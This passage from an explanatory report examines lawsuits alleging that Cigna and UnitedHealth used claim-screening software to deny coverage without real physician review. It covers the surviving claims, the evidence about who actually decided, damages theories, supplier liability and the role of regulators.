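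ERISA also displaces most state-law claims about benefits. Law360 (2025) reports that a federal appeals court relied on this in December 2025 to uphold the dismissal of a worker's state-law claims against UnitedHealth over $25,000, in a case that did not involve AI.

Six members sued Cigna in California. According to the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), the members allege that Cigna said physicians would decide whether care was medically necessary, but used PxDx to deny claims in batches that doctors merely signed. Judge Dale Drozd ruled on their three legal claims at the end of March 2025.

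| Claim | What the members have to show | Who can pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits owed (ERISA) | The plan covered the treatment | Nobody |
| Breach of fiduciary duty (ERISA) | Cigna failed in its duty to act for the members when it decided claims | Three of the six |
| Unfair competition (California) | Cigna's practice was unlawful, unfair or deceptive | Two of the six |

The benefits claim is the only one of the three that directly concerns whether a denial was wrong. It failed because the members hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*. Drozd allowed them to try again (Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025)).

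The other two survived because Cigna's rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025)). Three members, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, lost all their claims. Cigna (2024) had argued that those three lacked standing, meaning they hadn't suffered the kind of harm that lets a person sue.

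Cigna denies breaking the law. In its answer to the suit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". That seems doubtful, since the software compares codes with a list, but the label hardly matters because the dispute is about what the doctors did. Cigna has also said that the lawsuits rest on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how the process works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

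*Minute Order* (2026), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, set an October 15 deadline for the members' motion to certify a class and gives Cigna until December 23 to oppose it. The last briefs on that motion are due in February 2027.

### Evidence of who decided

Under the law, these suits have come to focus on whether a person truly made the decision, although patients presumably care more about whether it was right. UnitedHealth could have broken its contract by letting the nH Predict software decide, even if the software were right about 99 patients in 100. If a doctor read every file carefully but was wrong half the time, the contract claim would probably fail, and each patient would have to appeal.

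Both sides will need evidence about ordinary working days at the insurer.

| Evidence | Would help the patients | Would help the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Computer logs | Doctors signed without opening the record | Doctors opened the record and stayed in it long enough to read it |
| Denial letters | Staff prepared the letter before the doctor saw the case | The doctor wrote reasons specific to the patient |
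| Instructions to staff | Coordinators had to justify every day past the forecast | Written policy told them to ignore the forecast when the notes pointed elsewhere |
| Discipline and bonuses | Managers penalized staff who departed from the forecast | Staff often departed from it without any consequence |
| Testimony | Former reviewers say they approved whatever the screen showed | Reviewers can explain individual cases from their notes |

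No single piece of evidence is likely to be enough. A file can stay open longer than the review took because the doctor went to lunch, and a short review may be adequate if a nurse has already summarized a simple case. The patients' position would be strongest if the logs, the instructions and the discipline records all supported it.

The members suing Cigna start with better evidence than the patients suing UnitedHealth, because ProPublica has published an average review time of 1.2 seconds. Cigna could respond that doctors made the medical judgment earlier, when they decided which diagnoses justify each test, and that the doctors who later signed the denials were only applying it. This defense might work if the plan requires doctors to set the criteria, but it is weak if the plan requires a doctor to evaluate each patient's need for care.

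### What the patients could win

Accuracy becomes relevant again when a court calculates damages. A patient who paid for a nursing home after a denial will want that money back. UnitedHealth can argue that a doctor who read the file would have ended coverage on the same day, so the missing review cost the patient nothing. To settle that dispute, someone has to go through the patient's records and decide what Medicare covered.

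The patients' lawyers avoid this problem by arguing, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), that members overpaid for their insurance because they paid for review by clinicians and didn't get it. Under this theory, every member of the class could recover part of the premium, even if the denial was correct. Alternatively, the lawyers ask for compensation for the broken promise itself.

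Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the class has 50,000 members who each paid $30 a month for two years, and an expert values the missing review at a tenth of the premium. Each member would get $72, for a total of $3.6 million. If 13 percent of the denials were wrong, as in the federal audit described earlier, and UnitedHealth instead had to repay the $4,000 that each of those patients had spent on care, it would owe 6,500 people $26 million. The overpayment theory is easier to prove for a whole class but worth much less, and it offers little to members of the many plans that charge no premium of their own.

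UnitedHealth has also raised the filed-rate doctrine as a defense against the overpayment theory. Under this doctrine, courts generally won't award damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved, and Medicare Advantage insurers submit their pricing to CMS. The patients' lawyers objected that the company had raised the defense more than a year after the deadline. They also cited an earlier Minnesota case in which the doctrine didn't protect an insurer that hadn't told the regulator about the disputed practice. On September 1, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add the defense without deciding whether it is valid.

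Class certification may matter more than any of this. UnitedHealth argues that the patients' cases differ too much for a class action. If the court agrees, patients would have to sue individually, and few could find a lawyer willing to take a case over a nursing home bill of a few thousand dollars.

The remaining claims probably can't lead to large awards for suffering or death, because contract law mostly compensates people for financial losses. Tunheim dismissed the bad faith claims, which might have allowed larger awards. In the Cigna case, the most useful result for members could be an order that doctors properly review the old denials.

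### Reviewers and software suppliers

The patients have sued companies, not the doctors who signed the denials. A contract claim is against the insurer that issued the policy, and a medical director employed by the insurer usually isn't a party to that policy. The insurer also has far more money than the doctor. A state licensing board could question a doctor who signs denials without reading the files, but that wouldn't compensate the patient.

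The doctors still matter as witnesses. Elkins ordered UnitedHealth not to limit its search for people involved in ending coverage to the medical directors who had reviewed the named patients' cases. A reviewer who testifies that there was no time to read the files would damage the company's defense and might also be admitting to poor professional conduct. Recording the reasons for each decision protects both the reviewer and the insurer.

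Patients also have difficulty holding a software supplier liable. naviHealth is a defendant in the Minnesota case, but there it belongs to the same group as the insurer and performs the reviews. In Kentucky, the patients sued only Humana. They did not buy insurance from the owner of nH Predict, so they have no contract with it to enforce. If Humana loses, it might try to recover some of the money from its supplier, but whether it could would depend on their contract. An insurer would have a weak case against a supplier that had warned it to use the forecasts only as a guide.

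### What regulators can do that patients can't

A regulator can open an investigation when a rule requires a clinician's review and there is evidence in the insurer's logs that none took place. It doesn't have to exhaust a patient's appeals, certify a class or identify a promise in the policy. Some regulators can also examine the software, as state law allows the insurance commissioners in Texas and Washington to do. Which regulator is responsible depends on the type of plan.

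| Type of plan | Main regulator of denials | Main obstacle to a private suit |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | CMS | Unfinished appeals, and federal law displaces most state claims |
| Employer plan that pays its own claims | US Labor Department | ERISA limits what members can recover |
| Employer plan bought from an insurer | State insurance department, with the Labor Department | ERISA still limits what members can recover |
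| Plan that a person buys directly | State insurance department | Fewer federal limits, so state bad faith claims are often possible |

The new state laws on human review probably do little to protect people in Medicare Advantage. Judge Tunheim held that federal standards displaced three states' laws on fair claims handling, and laws on who must review a denial regulate much the same subject. An insurance commissioner who tried to enforce a human review law against a Medicare Advantage plan would likely face the same argument. These members depend on CMS for enforcement, and its penalties don't go toward patients' nursing home bills.

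Regulators can sometimes get money for patients without each patient having to sue. For example, the Labor Department's settlement with the administrator accused of denying claims in bulk created a fund for them. Private suits can force companies to disclose records that a regulator might never request or publish. A court may seal some of what UnitedHealth hands over, but evidence that the patients use at trial would normally become public.
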